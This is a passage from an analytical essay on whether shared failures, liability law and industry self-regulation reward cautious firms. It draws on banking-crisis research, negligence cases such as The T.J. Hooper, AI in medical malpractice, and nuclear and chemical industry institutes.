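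### Buying failed rivals cheaply

Survivors can also profit by buying their failed rivals' assets. In the earlier example based on Acharya and Yorulmazer, ten banks each have £30 million to spend if they stay healthy. A failed bank's loans are worth £100 million to another bank and £60 million to an outside investor. When enough banks fail, the price depends on how much cash buyers have rather than on what the loans are worth. This is called *cash-in-the-market pricing*. If outside investors have £300 million in total and the government does not intervene, a healthy bank's gain changes as follows.

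| Failed banks | Price of a failed bank | Value of the loans that £30 million buys | Healthy bank's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £100 million | £30 million | None |
| 3 | £70 million | £42.9 million | £12.9 million |
| 4 | £60 million | £50 million | £20 million |
| 6 | £60 million | £50 million | £20 million |
| 8 | £45 million | £66.7 million | £36.7 million |
| 9 | £36.7 million | £81.8 million | £51.8 million |

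Outside investors keep the price at £60 million until they run short of cash too, and then it falls again. In the model, banks would always lend to different industries if the government never rescued anyone, because each would want cash when the others were selling.

A rescue reduces these gains even for healthy banks that take no part in it. When eight banks fail, the two healthy banks and the outside investors have £360 million in total. The government can sell all eight failed banks for £45 million each, or rescue two and sell the other six for £60 million each. It collects £360 million from the sales either way, but the rescue cuts each healthy bank's gain from £36.7 million to £20 million and lets the owners of two failed banks keep their business.

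Healthy banks can benefit from their rivals' failures only if they have cash to buy assets. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite research on airlines and other industries in which firms sold assets at large discounts, especially when their competitors were also in trouble. A careful firm that spent its reserves getting through the crisis would lose the discounted assets to other buyers.

### Helping the survivors

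Acharya and Yorulmazer propose that the government help healthy banks buy the failed ones instead of rescuing the failures. When four banks fail in the example, the six healthy banks can afford only three of them at £60 million each. The government could rescue the fourth and collect £180 million from selling the other three. Or it could give each healthy bank £10 million so that they could buy all four. It would then collect £240 million, which is the same £180 million after subtracting the £60 million it gave out.

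The two policies cost the public the same and keep all the loans with people who know how to manage them, but they reward banks differently. Under the rescue, each healthy bank gains £20 million, and the owners of each failed bank have a one-in-four chance of keeping a business worth £100 million. If the government helps the buyers instead, each healthy bank gains £36.7 million and the owners of the failed banks get nothing.

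This can also make banks less inclined to copy one another. In the earlier two-bank example, both lent to the same industry because surviving alone was worth £20 million and being rescued together was worth £50 million. Whatever the chance of failure, two such banks will choose different industries only if surviving alone is worth more than a shared rescue. Help for a sole survivor would therefore have to raise its gain above £50 million. If the government also took half of the owners' shares in any bank it rescued, a gain of just over £25 million would be enough.

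A government that helps surviving banks buy failed ones must still rescue banks when all of them fail, because there is no survivor to help. Acharya and Yorulmazer prove that helping the buyers leads banks to differ in at least as many circumstances as rescuing failed banks does, provided each healthy bank has enough cash to buy a failed one at the price outsiders would pay.

Governments often help buyers take over failed banks by promising to share future losses on the banks' loans or to take some of the loans back. During the American savings and loan crisis, the federal insurer of savings institutions tried to merge failed ones with stronger ones, limited bidding by other kinds of company, and offered buyers tax benefits. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a survey of 104 bank failures in 24 countries, mostly in the 1980s. Other banks took over 49 of the failed banks, while governments rescued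 22 and liquidated 31.

One weakness of the policy is that banks that stayed healthy by luck would receive the same help as banks that had paid for their safety over many years. Voters might also object to giving public money to the banks that need it least.

### Whether careful banks gain market share

In *How Does Capital Affect Bank Performance During Financial Crises?* (2011), Berger and Bouwman studied how capital affected US banks' survival and market share over about 25 years. The period included two banking crises, one in the early 1990s and one that began in 2007, and three crises that began in financial markets, such as the 1987 stock market crash.

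Berger and Bouwman found that more capital helped small banks survive and gain market share at all times, but helped medium and large banks mainly during banking crises. The larger banks fit the running example, in which caution helps a firm when its rivals fail. Small banks with more capital had an advantage in ordinary years too, so they had no lost market share to recover when a crisis came. Better managers might both keep more capital and attract more customers, which could explain some of these results, although Berger and Bouwman ran many additional tests.

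Bank failures also seem to separate weak banks from sound ones reasonably well. *Bank Failures* (2026) reviews evidence that most banks that failed, even those that suffered a run, were probably already insolvent. Creditors usually recovered little, which suggests that the loans were bad, though this evidence is weaker if closing a bank itself destroys much of the value of its loans. Examiners later mostly blamed losses, the economy or poor governance, and rarely blamed runs except in the Great Depression.

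The biggest banks are an exception. *Survival of the Biggest* (Baron, Schularick and Zimmermann, 2023) uses the accounts of more than 11,000 banks in 17 countries since 1870. In banking crises, each country's five largest banks typically gained market share, even though they had taken more risk beforehand than other banks and their stock lost more value. About 40% of the total growth in the largest banks' share of assets came in the years after crises.

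The five largest banks disappeared less often than those ranked sixth to twentieth, mostly because the government treated the two groups differently. It often saved a top-five bank that was close to failing, while the smaller banks were more often merged or closed. Depositors were also less likely to abandon a large bank. When a bank's shares collapsed, it usually lost many of its deposits if it was small but few if it was large, perhaps because depositors expected the government to protect them.

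These results are consistent with Berger and Bouwman's, because a small bank with plenty of capital can outlast other small banks and still lose business to a very large bank that the government rescues. The results also show that customers may stay with a careless firm, or even move to it, if they think somebody will rescue it.

### Why weak banks stayed weak

A crisis could also teach careless banks to be more careful. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011), in *This Time Is the Same*, tested this with 347 American financial firms, nearly all of them banks, that went through two crises. The first came in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt, and the losses soon brought down the large hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. The second began in 2007 and was much worse.

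The banks that suffered most in 1998 did relatively badly the next time, though they should have done relatively well if they had learned from the experience. For each percentage point that a bank's shares lost in 1998, they lost an extra 0.66 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. By the end of 2009, 26 of the 347 firms (7.5%) had failed. A bank whose 1998 return was one standard deviation (12.5 points) worse was 5 percentage points more likely to fail.

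The chief executive of Lehman Brothers said in March 2008, "We learned a ton in '98." Lehman went bankrupt six months later. Some firms may have learned, though. Fahlenbrach and colleagues mention that Goldman Sachs began borrowing for longer periods in 2004, after one of its executives spent years worrying about another crisis like the one in 1998.

The pattern held whether or not a bank still had the same chief executive. It appeared only among the larger half of the banks and came mostly from the worst-performing fifth of firms in 1998. Investors could not easily have spotted these firms in good times, because a bank's performance in the 1998 crisis did not predict its share returns in 2005 and 2006.

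Fifty-one firms were in the bottom third in both crises, compared with about 39 if the crises had been unrelated, so the persistence was real but far from complete. Before both crises, these firms had grown faster, borrowed more and relied more on short-term loans, which lenders can quickly refuse to renew. In the three years before the second crisis, their assets grew 70% faster than those of the other firms, or roughly 17% a year against 10%. Three years at those rates would make them about 20% larger relative to their rivals, and a crisis has to reverse that lead before careful banks gain anything.

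This is weaker evidence against market correction than it appears. The sample includes only firms that existed in both 1998 and 2006, so it leaves out any that disappeared in between. It shows that many survivors didn't change, which is a failure of learning rather than of selection. The punishment in 1998 was also mild. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates three times, and the typical bank's shares rose 12% in the six months after their lowest point.

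Fahlenbrach and colleagues add that some banks may have tried to become safer but bought assets that turned out to be riskier than they looked. Others may have kept their old strategy because it made money for shareholders, even after allowing for the higher risk of failure.

Berger and Bouwman measured market share, which is more direct evidence about selection than the share prices and failures that Fahlenbrach and colleagues measured. Together, the two studies suggest that prepared banks do better in a banking crisis but that the crisis does little to make unprepared banks prepare. Correction then has to come from careful banks taking business from careless ones, and rescues interfere with that process.

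### How far automation resembles banking

Banks are unusually easy to sell because another bank can take over a failed bank's loans and depositors within days. A retailer or hospital that closes because its software has failed is usually not for sale, since its owners expect to reopen. A rival with spare capacity can win its customers without buying the business.

If a failure bankrupted many delegating firms, though, cautious firms could acquire their staff, equipment and customers together, which would ease the capacity shortage that can stop a small group of cautious firms from growing. The running example assumed that business lost by delegating firms disappears, in which case one shared failure makes up for about 26 ordinary years of slower growth. If cautious firms with half the market picked up half of that lost business, the failure would make up for about 33 years.

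The buyer might also acquire the fault that made its rivals fail. If twenty lenders had used the same faulty model, a careful competitor could buy their loans cheaply but would have to work out which ones were bad. If a business had run on a supplier's system for years, its staff might not know how to run it without that system, so a cautious firm that bought it could become dependent on the same supplier.

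Caution in automation is also much harder to measure than capital in banking. Regulators define capital and banks publish it, yet it was of limited use as a warning in 2006. In the study by Fahlenbrach and colleagues, every bank that reported the standard measure met the legal minimum, and the average was well above it. Firms that automate have no comparable figure. They could report how many decisions an employee checks or how long they took to recover in their last test, but a customer or lender would have to trust that the checks were thorough and the test realistic.

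Banking crises have been frequent enough for people to learn what they cost. Berger and Bouwman compared five financial crises that occurred within 25 years. Technology outages are usually short, and large shared losses from AI mistakes are still undocumented. Managers therefore have little basis for estimating how much their firm would gain if it were the only one to avoid such an outage or loss.

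Perotti and Suarez's argument also depends on new banks needing a licence. A regulator can keep survivors' profits higher for a few years by delaying new licences. In most other trades, anyone can start a competing business after a failure, and the newcomer may delegate even more than the firms that failed. The argument fits technology suppliers better than their customers, because starting a cloud company or AI developer takes a lot of money and time. When Change Healthcare's system went down, its established rivals signed long-term contracts with its customers.

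Governments could still adapt the idea of helping survivors. After the attack on Change, the American government could have paid unaffected clearinghouses to connect stranded hospitals and doctors faster. This would have restored payments and rewarded suppliers that had kept working. In other industries, governments could pay unaffected firms to hire temporary staff and take on their rivals' customers. That would work only if some firms had kept running and had room to grow, and the government would have to arrange it before the outage ended.

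## Industry custom as the legal standard of care

Some shared failures lead to lawsuits. If the people harmed can make a careless firm pay damages, the firm loses some of what it saved by skipping precautions, even if all its rivals failed at the same time. Lawsuits could therefore put careless firms at a disadvantage to careful ones when the failure itself did not. Whether they do depends largely on how much weight judges and juries give to industry custom.

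In American law, most such claims are for *negligence*. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury. The *standard of care* is the level of precaution a defendant must have taken to avoid being found negligent. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), describe a common test from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

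For example, suppose a firm has a 5% chance each year of causing £10 million of harm, and human checks would cut that to 2%. The checks would prevent an average of £300,000 of harm a year. A firm that refuses to add them is negligent if they cost £200,000 a year, but not if they cost £400,000.

Courts rarely have such figures. It is much easier to find out what other firms do, so lawyers on both sides offer evidence of *industry custom*, the usual practice in a trade.

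### From usual practice to reasonable care

Some nineteenth-century judges treated custom as the whole test. In *Titus v. Bradford* (1890), a railroad carried the bodies of standard-gauge cars on the wheels of narrow-gauge ones. Where the parts did not fit, workers filled the gap with hardwood blocks and tied them on with telegraph wire. After a brakeman died, Pennsylvania's highest court overturned a verdict against the railroad because he had known the risk and because at least two other narrow-gauge railroads did the same. Justice Mitchell, who wrote the opinion, called ordinary usage "the unbending test of negligence". Under his rule, a jury could not condemn what everyone in the business did, even if the practice was dangerous and the employer knew of a safer one.

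When industry custom sets the legal standard of care, an industry can lower its own standard. If all the firms in a trade drop a precaution, none of them is negligent for lacking it.

The US Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Texas and Pacific Railway v. Behymer* (1903). A conductor had ordered a brakeman onto the icy roofs of freight cars. The train stopped suddenly, the brakeman's trousers caught on a projecting nail, and he fell between the cars. The railroad wanted its liability to depend on whether the crew had handled the train in the usual way. Justice Holmes rejected that test. He wrote that "What usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that reasonable prudence sets the standard whether or not people usually meet it.

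### The T.J. Hooper

The best-known case on custom arose from a voyage that began on 7 March 1928, when the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia heading north, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. A gale reached them off New Jersey the next day. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both barges sank on 10 March after the tugs had rescued the crews.

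A government station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, but neither tug received them. The *Hooper*'s radio belonged to its captain and hardly worked, and the *Montrose*'s captain had a faulty home-made set. Four other tugs with similar tows had left at the same time and gone into the breakwater on 8 March. Three of their captains testified. All three had received forecasts by radio, and two admitted that seeing other tugs head for shelter had also influenced them.

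In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, the trial judge, Coxe, held the owner of the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* responsible for failing to supply working radios. No statute required radios on such tugs, but one captain testified that 90% of coastwise tugs had one, and Coxe thought the practice almost universal. On that view, the two tugs fell short of the industry's existing custom.

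The appeal court reached the same result for a different reason. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found no general custom, because only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the rest left it to their crews. The owner was still not excused, because a suitable set was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges particularly needed weather warnings. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. He added that some precautions are so important that a firm has no excuse for omitting them, even if every other firm does.

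That passage went further than the case required. Hand added that some tugs had radios and others did not, so the court only had to side with the owners who thought radios necessary. The court also had unusually good evidence, because four competitors with radios had faced the same weather and come to no harm.

A failure that stops every firm provides no such comparison. If all six tugs had lacked radios, all six might have been caught in the gale, and the owner's lawyers could have argued that nobody in the business thought a radio necessary. A court could still have found the whole trade negligent, but it would have had to imagine how much a radio would have helped. Managers face the same difficulty in learning from a failure that no competitor escaped.

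### Why doctors could set their own standard

For most of the twentieth century, American courts judged doctors by customary practice, much as Mitchell had judged railroads. Peters (2024) gives two reasons in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*. Judges thought jurors unfit to decide that a practice most doctors followed was wrong, and they trusted doctors to put patients ahead of profit.

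The most famous exception is Hunter's opinion in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), from the Supreme Court of Washington state. Barbara Helling had seen two eye specialists since 1959 about her short sight and her contact lenses. They first tested her for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, in October 1968, when she was 32. By then she had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. A jury found for the doctors. The Supreme Court reversed the decision and held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, so a new jury would decide only the damages. The test was simple, harmless and inexpensive, and the court thought it so necessary that the profession's practice did not excuse the failure to give it.

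The cost comparison is less clear than the opinion suggests. If a test cost $10, finding one patient in 25,000 would cost about $250,000, and doctors would have to repeat the tests as patients got older. The court did not do this calculation. In a separate opinion, Justice Utter agreed with the result but found it illogical to accuse the doctors of carelessness. He thought the court was in effect imposing something close to *strict liability*, under which a defendant pays for harm without having been at fault. Other courts did not follow *Helling* directly, according to a history that Froomkin and colleagues cite.

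Courts elsewhere moved away from custom more slowly. By 2000, according to Peters, 12 American jurisdictions had expressly stopped deferring to medical custom and nine more had begun to ask what a reasonable doctor would do. Many others let expert witnesses say whether treatment was acceptable without asking how common it was. But some courts still defer to custom. In 2017, Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a decision stating that customary care need not be "scientifically tested or proven effective".

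### The 2024 restatement

The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its *restatements* summarise the law for courts, which can adopt or ignore them. The institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) reports that its members approved a restatement on medical malpractice in 2024. The restatement defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. A doctor who does what most doctors do can therefore still be negligent, if doctors themselves would not regard it as competent.

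The drafters had trouble deciding how much weight custom should keep. Peters, who advised them, reports that an early version presumed customary practice to be good enough unless someone proved otherwise. Objections came mainly from the plaintiffs' side, and the drafters removed the presumption in a January 2024 compromise. The comments still describe prevailing practices as usually competent. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

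Another part of the restatement protects doctors who follow an authoritative practice guideline. A doctor can use the guideline to rebut a claim of negligence, and a court may find it sufficient proof of acceptable care. Patients get no matching right to use a guideline against a doctor who ignored it. In *A Bridge Too Far*, Stewart and Peck (2025) object that no court has ever adopted such a one-sided rule and that many guidelines conflict or serve their writers' interests. Both advised on the restatement as critics of this provision, and Peck runs a law firm, the Center for Constitutional Litigation.

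The new definition still leaves the judgement to the profession. If most doctors came to regard unsupervised AI diagnosis as competent, a court applying the restatement would probably accept it. The rule helps most when a profession knows that its usual practice falls short of its knowledge. Peters gives the example of diabetes care, where only a quarter of patients were getting the recommended number of annual tests fifteen years after a major study established the value of strict glucose control.

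### What a careful firm gains in court

When courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, a firm can readily defend copying its rivals but has to justify doing something different. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that this taxes innovators and subsidises firms that replicate conventional technology. A doctor who tries a better treatment takes a legal risk that a doctor using the usual one avoids. University doctors have often told Peters that it was safer to "stay in the pack", even if that meant using methods that research had discredited.

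A cautious firm's legal risk depends heavily on whether it adds human checks to the system its rivals use or replaces that system. Take the firm with a 5% chance of causing £10 million of harm, and suppose delegation is the custom in its trade. Suppose also that victims win 20% of cases against firms that followed the custom and 60% against firms that did not. These percentages are invented.

| What the firm does | Average harm per year | Average damages per year |
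|---|---|---|
| Uses the common system without checks | £500,000 | £100,000 |
| Uses the common system and adds checks | £200,000 | £40,000 |
| Replaces the common system with its own staff | £200,000 | £120,000 |

Adding checks prevents £300,000 of harm but saves the firm only £60,000 in damages. If the checks cost £200,000, they are worthwhile for society but not for the firm. The firm that relies on its own staff causes less than half as much harm as a delegating rival but pays more in damages.

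If courts instead applied Hand's cost test without error, the delegating firm would pay for all the harm it caused, £500,000 a year. Firms with the checks would pay nothing, because they had taken reasonable care. The checks would be well worth their £200,000 cost. The law could therefore reward caution strongly, but the reward shrinks as courts give more weight to custom.

Managers already have a reason to do what their competitors do, because they share the blame if everyone fails. When custom is the legal standard of care, the firm's lawyers have the same reason. Following custom can also make it harder to find evidence that a common practice is bad. Peters recalls that cancer surgeons were once so sure of radical mastectomy, an extensive form of breast removal, that they prevented clinical trials of it for decades. While they all used this operation, there were few patients who had received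 other treatments to compare the results with.

### When the machine becomes the standard

Custom can slow the spread of a new technology, since early adopters depart from it. Froomkin and colleagues expect malpractice law to favour AI eventually. They argue that if an AI system is demonstrably better than human specialists at some kind of diagnosis, a hospital that doesn't use it makes avoidable mistakes, and patients can sue over them. Courts have changed the standard of care quickly before, requiring X-rays for suspected fractures soon after the technology appeared. The automated defibrillator became the standard for first responders in 1988, about a decade after the first articles on its clinical use.

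AI should spread faster than most medical equipment, because a hospital can send its scans to a computer elsewhere instead of buying a machine. Once diagnosis by AI is the standard of care, relying on it reduces a hospital's legal exposure, and relying on human diagnosticians becomes "the risky legal strategy". A doctor who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong is in an especially weak position. Hospitals would then have both legal and financial reasons to lay off the doctors.

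Froomkin and colleagues call the result a *diagnostic monoculture*. The AI learns from medical records, but eventually most of those records contain its own diagnoses. If it consistently misreads some set of symptoms, doctors act on the error and nobody produces the data that would reveal it. Fewer people also have the training to notice the error.

This complicates the hope that *The T.J. Hooper* will protect caution. The legal pressure to adopt AI would come earliest in states that ask what a reasonable doctor would do. In states that follow custom, it would be weaker until most of the specialty had adopted the system. A court willing to fault a whole trade for lagging behind could therefore fault a hospital for keeping its human diagnosticians, much as Hand faulted tugs that relied on their crews to watch the sky. That could be a mistake, because the diagnosticians may be worth keeping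 for when the AI fails, even if they are worse at the average diagnosis. But a patient suing over a single missed tumour has no reason to consider their value as a backup.

A medical system can also become standard before anyone knows whether it works. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that prediction, but the malpractice verdicts continued, and hospitals use the monitors in about 85% of American births.

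It is unclear how close medicine is to making AI use part of the standard of care. A CAFE commentary on AI diagnosis cites an American Medical Association survey in which 66% of physicians said they used AI. But the survey counted uses such as writing up notes, so it does not show that AI diagnosis is customary.

Froomkin and colleagues consider several ways to change the law. Excusing doctors who never use AI would deprive patients of better diagnoses. A narrower exception would require doctors to consult the system but protect them when they overrule it, unless they were grossly negligent. Doctors might then overrule it too often. Froomkin and colleagues favour making the standard of care a machine plus "meaningful" review by a human doctor. They admit that "meaningful" is vague and that keeping the doctors would be expensive. But a large advantage of the rule is that a hospital could no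 longer undercut its rivals by dropping the reviewers, because every hospital would have to pay for them.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gives some idea of how jurors might judge a doctor who rejects an AI system's advice. In the experiment, 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a story in which an AI system recommended standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more leniently than doctors who rejected it. But when the AI recommended unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice and followed custom by giving standard treatment got no similar protection.

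In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table gives the percentage who sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
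| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Radiologists fared much worse when the AI had found what they missed than when they had used no AI. They fared little better, if at all, when the AI had missed it too. The differences between the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. In the brain-bleed case, support for the patient fell from 73% to 49% when the researchers also told participants how often the AI's alarms were false. In the lung-cancer case, it fell only from 79% to 73%.

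A firm that keeps people to check an AI system therefore creates a record of every disagreement, and a lawyer can use that record whenever the person was wrong. Cases where the person was right and the machine was wrong seldom reach court, because nobody was hurt. But neither experiment tested a firm that had removed all its human reviewers, and jurors might be harsher on a hospital where no doctor had looked at the scan. Participants also read a short summary alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses for days and then argue with one another.

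### How often courts condemn a whole trade

People who trust the courts can reply that *The T.J. Hooper* makes shared carelessness legally risky, because if every firm skips a cheap precaution, a single ruling can expose them all to claims. Froomkin and colleagues say that, outside medicine, American courts have been willing to require more precautions than an industry wanted to take.

There seems to be no count of how often this happens. One legal database lists 250 later cases that cite the Second Circuit's opinion in *The T. J. Hooper*, but lawyers cite it whenever custom comes up, including in cases where the defendant had done less than its competitors. In medicine, at least, patients find it hard to win even with strong evidence. Peters reviews studies in which independent doctors assessed malpractice cases that had gone to trial. Patients won only about half the cases that those doctors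 thought they should win. Juries find for plaintiffs in other injury cases about twice as often as in malpractice cases.

Recent technology cases are mostly about one company's conduct. In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 death involving its Autopilot driving system, and the company faced about $243 million in damages. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue a gross negligence claim against CrowdStrike over its faulty 2024 update, without deciding whether CrowdStrike was negligent. Delta alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault.

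Delta's claim targets the supplier, whose precautions would protect every customer at once but whose incentive to invest in safety may be the weakest. But contracts often limit what a customer can recover. CrowdStrike has said that its contract with Delta caps its liability at single-digit millions of dollars, while Delta says it lost roughly $500 million. People without a contract face another obstacle, because American courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. A patient injured by a faulty model could sue, but a shop that lost a day's sales because its customers' bank was down probably could not.

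Damages would also have to be very large to reverse the effect of a shared failure. In the running example, suppose a failure hits every firm once in twenty years and leaves the delegating firms with 40% of their former business. Cautious firms would keep pace in the long run only if courts then cut the delegating firms to about 20% and took nothing from the cautious ones. Judges might hesitate to do that to most of an industry at once, as New York's judges hesitated to close its banks in 1857. If insurers paid the damages and had charged all the firms the same premium, cautious firms would bear part of the cost too.

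Courts are also slow. Hand's ruling came more than four years after the barges sank, and Helling won her appeal more than five years after her diagnosis. A cautious firm that had spent its reserves might not last long enough to benefit from a ruling against its rivals. But the ruling could still change what firms do before the next failure. For example, a tug owner who read Hand's opinion in 1932 had a good reason to buy radios before the next storm.

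### Statutes that reward following a framework

Legislators can give firms a standard other than custom. Since 2018, Ohio has offered businesses a defence against certain claims over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one published by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Utah passed a similar law in 2021.

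Texas has extended the idea to AI. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits certain harmful uses of AI. A company that finds its own violation, for example through testing, has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a comparable one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so the defence does not protect a company from an ordinary negligence claim. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, contained a similar defence, but the legislature postponed the act before it took effect.

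Such a defence can let a cautious firm depart from industry custom. If a framework called for a tested fallback, a firm that built one could cite the framework even if none of its rivals had a fallback. The effect depends largely on what the framework requires, and many frameworks began as voluntary industry standards. NIST's AI framework calls for organisations to identify, measure and manage their risks, but it does not require a second supplier or a set number of human checks. A delegating firm might satisfy it largely by documenting the risks it had decided to accept.

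These defences are also one-sided in the way that Stewart and Peck criticise in the medical restatement. Ohio's law states that it does not create a minimum standard. A business that ignores the frameworks loses the defence, but ignoring them does not make it negligent, and it can still argue that it did what everyone else in its trade was doing.

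## Shared reputation and industry self-regulation

Firms in an industry can also raise their own standards, and they have a reason to when an accident at one firm costs the others money. If they police one another well, careless firms may become careful without losing any customers, so caution no longer depends on selection.

### The reputation commons

In 2002, the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett coined the term *reputation commons* for a reputation that all the firms in an industry share. The classic commons is a pasture where each herder gains from adding animals, but everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King explain that a reputation commons arises when one firm's conduct changes what people think of the others, and that it doesn't exist if observers can judge each firm separately. For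 example, news of contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salads.

Outsiders may also punish a whole industry because they cannot find the culprit. The American government could not tell which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, so it charged every chemical producer a fee to clean them up. Barnett and King also cite a study of car recalls in which General Motors lost more than Ford or Chrysler when one of those two recalled its cars.

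A shared reputation weakens selection for caution much as a shared supplier does, because it spreads the harm from one firm's failure to its competitors. This also gives those competitors a reason to intervene, but each firm would prefer to leave it to the others to protect the industry's reputation.

Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, and an accident at any of them costs each firm £10 million in lost trust. A precaution costs a firm £4 million a year and cuts its chance of an accident by ten percentage points. That saves the firm £1 million a year on average, so it will not buy the precaution on its own. If all ten firms buy it, each saves £10 million a year and gains £6 million after paying for it. But a firm that skips the precaution while the other nine buy it gains £9 million. This is the *free-rider problem*, and the industry can solve it only if skipping the precaution costs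 a firm more than £3 million a year. A firm with half the industry's sales would be an exception, because it would bear half of the £100 million loss from an accident. The precaution would save it £5 million a year, so it would gain by buying it whatever the others did.

### Three Mile Island and the nuclear institute

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, tells the best-known success story of industry self-regulation. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. Operators there had recovered in time, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three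 Mile Island.

The accident hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Shares in electric utilities fell, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down other plants with reactors from the same manufacturer for changes. The NRC did not approve construction of another reactor until 2012. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its founding chairman told Rees, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

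About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team watches the operators at work, examines records and interviews managers. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and shows the grades to the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant got a bad grade must face others whose own plants could suffer from its poor performance. The public does not see the grades, so electricity customers cannot use them to choose a supplier, and the pressure comes entirely from the industry, its insurers and its regulator.

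Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to change much. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that management was still failing, and the two most senior executives soon left. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. A company that ignored INPO therefore risked regulatory action as well as embarrassment.

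### Paying for another company's accident

American law also makes nuclear operators pay for one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, operators must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each plant. If an accident causes more harm than that, every operator owes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors in the country, these payments could total roughly $15 billion. The act limits the industry's liability to the insurance and these payments, and Congress would decide how to pay for any further harm.

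If all 95 reactors are equally likely to have such an accident, a company with one reactor can expect 94 out of 95 accidents to happen at other companies' plants, and it will have to pay each time. This gives it a strong reason to care how other companies run their reactors. But a careful operator pays the same as a careless one, so the payment does not itself reward caution.

The utilities probably founded INPO more out of fear of the regulator and public opinion than because of the act. In 1979, an operator could owe at most $5 million per reactor for another operator's accident, and claims from Three Mile Island never exceeded the private insurance. No operator has yet had to make such a payment.

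Mutual insurance rewards caution more directly. In 1980, the utilities set up what is now Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and the cost of buying electricity elsewhere while a plant is shut. Its policyholders own it, so they pay for one another's losses. The insurer requires them to belong to INPO and uses INPO's grades to help set premiums. A well-run plant therefore saves money each year, even if no accident happens anywhere.

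### Whether the institute made reactors safer

American reactors became more reliable. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every American utility with a nuclear plant joined, leaving no non-members to compare with. The NRC also introduced many new rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. From the 1990s, many states let power companies compete, which made each lost day of output more expensive, and several strong operators bought plants from weaker ones. Some of the later improvement may have come from this selection.

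The system did not catch every danger. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the problem in time to prevent the damage.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

On 3 December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

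In 1989, the industry's main American trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its codes contained over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could choose how much and by what method. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

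King and Lenox tested whether the programme made members cleaner, using government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals and compared each facility with others of similar size that made similar products. Companies that joined were dirtier than their peers to begin with and then improved more slowly than non-members.

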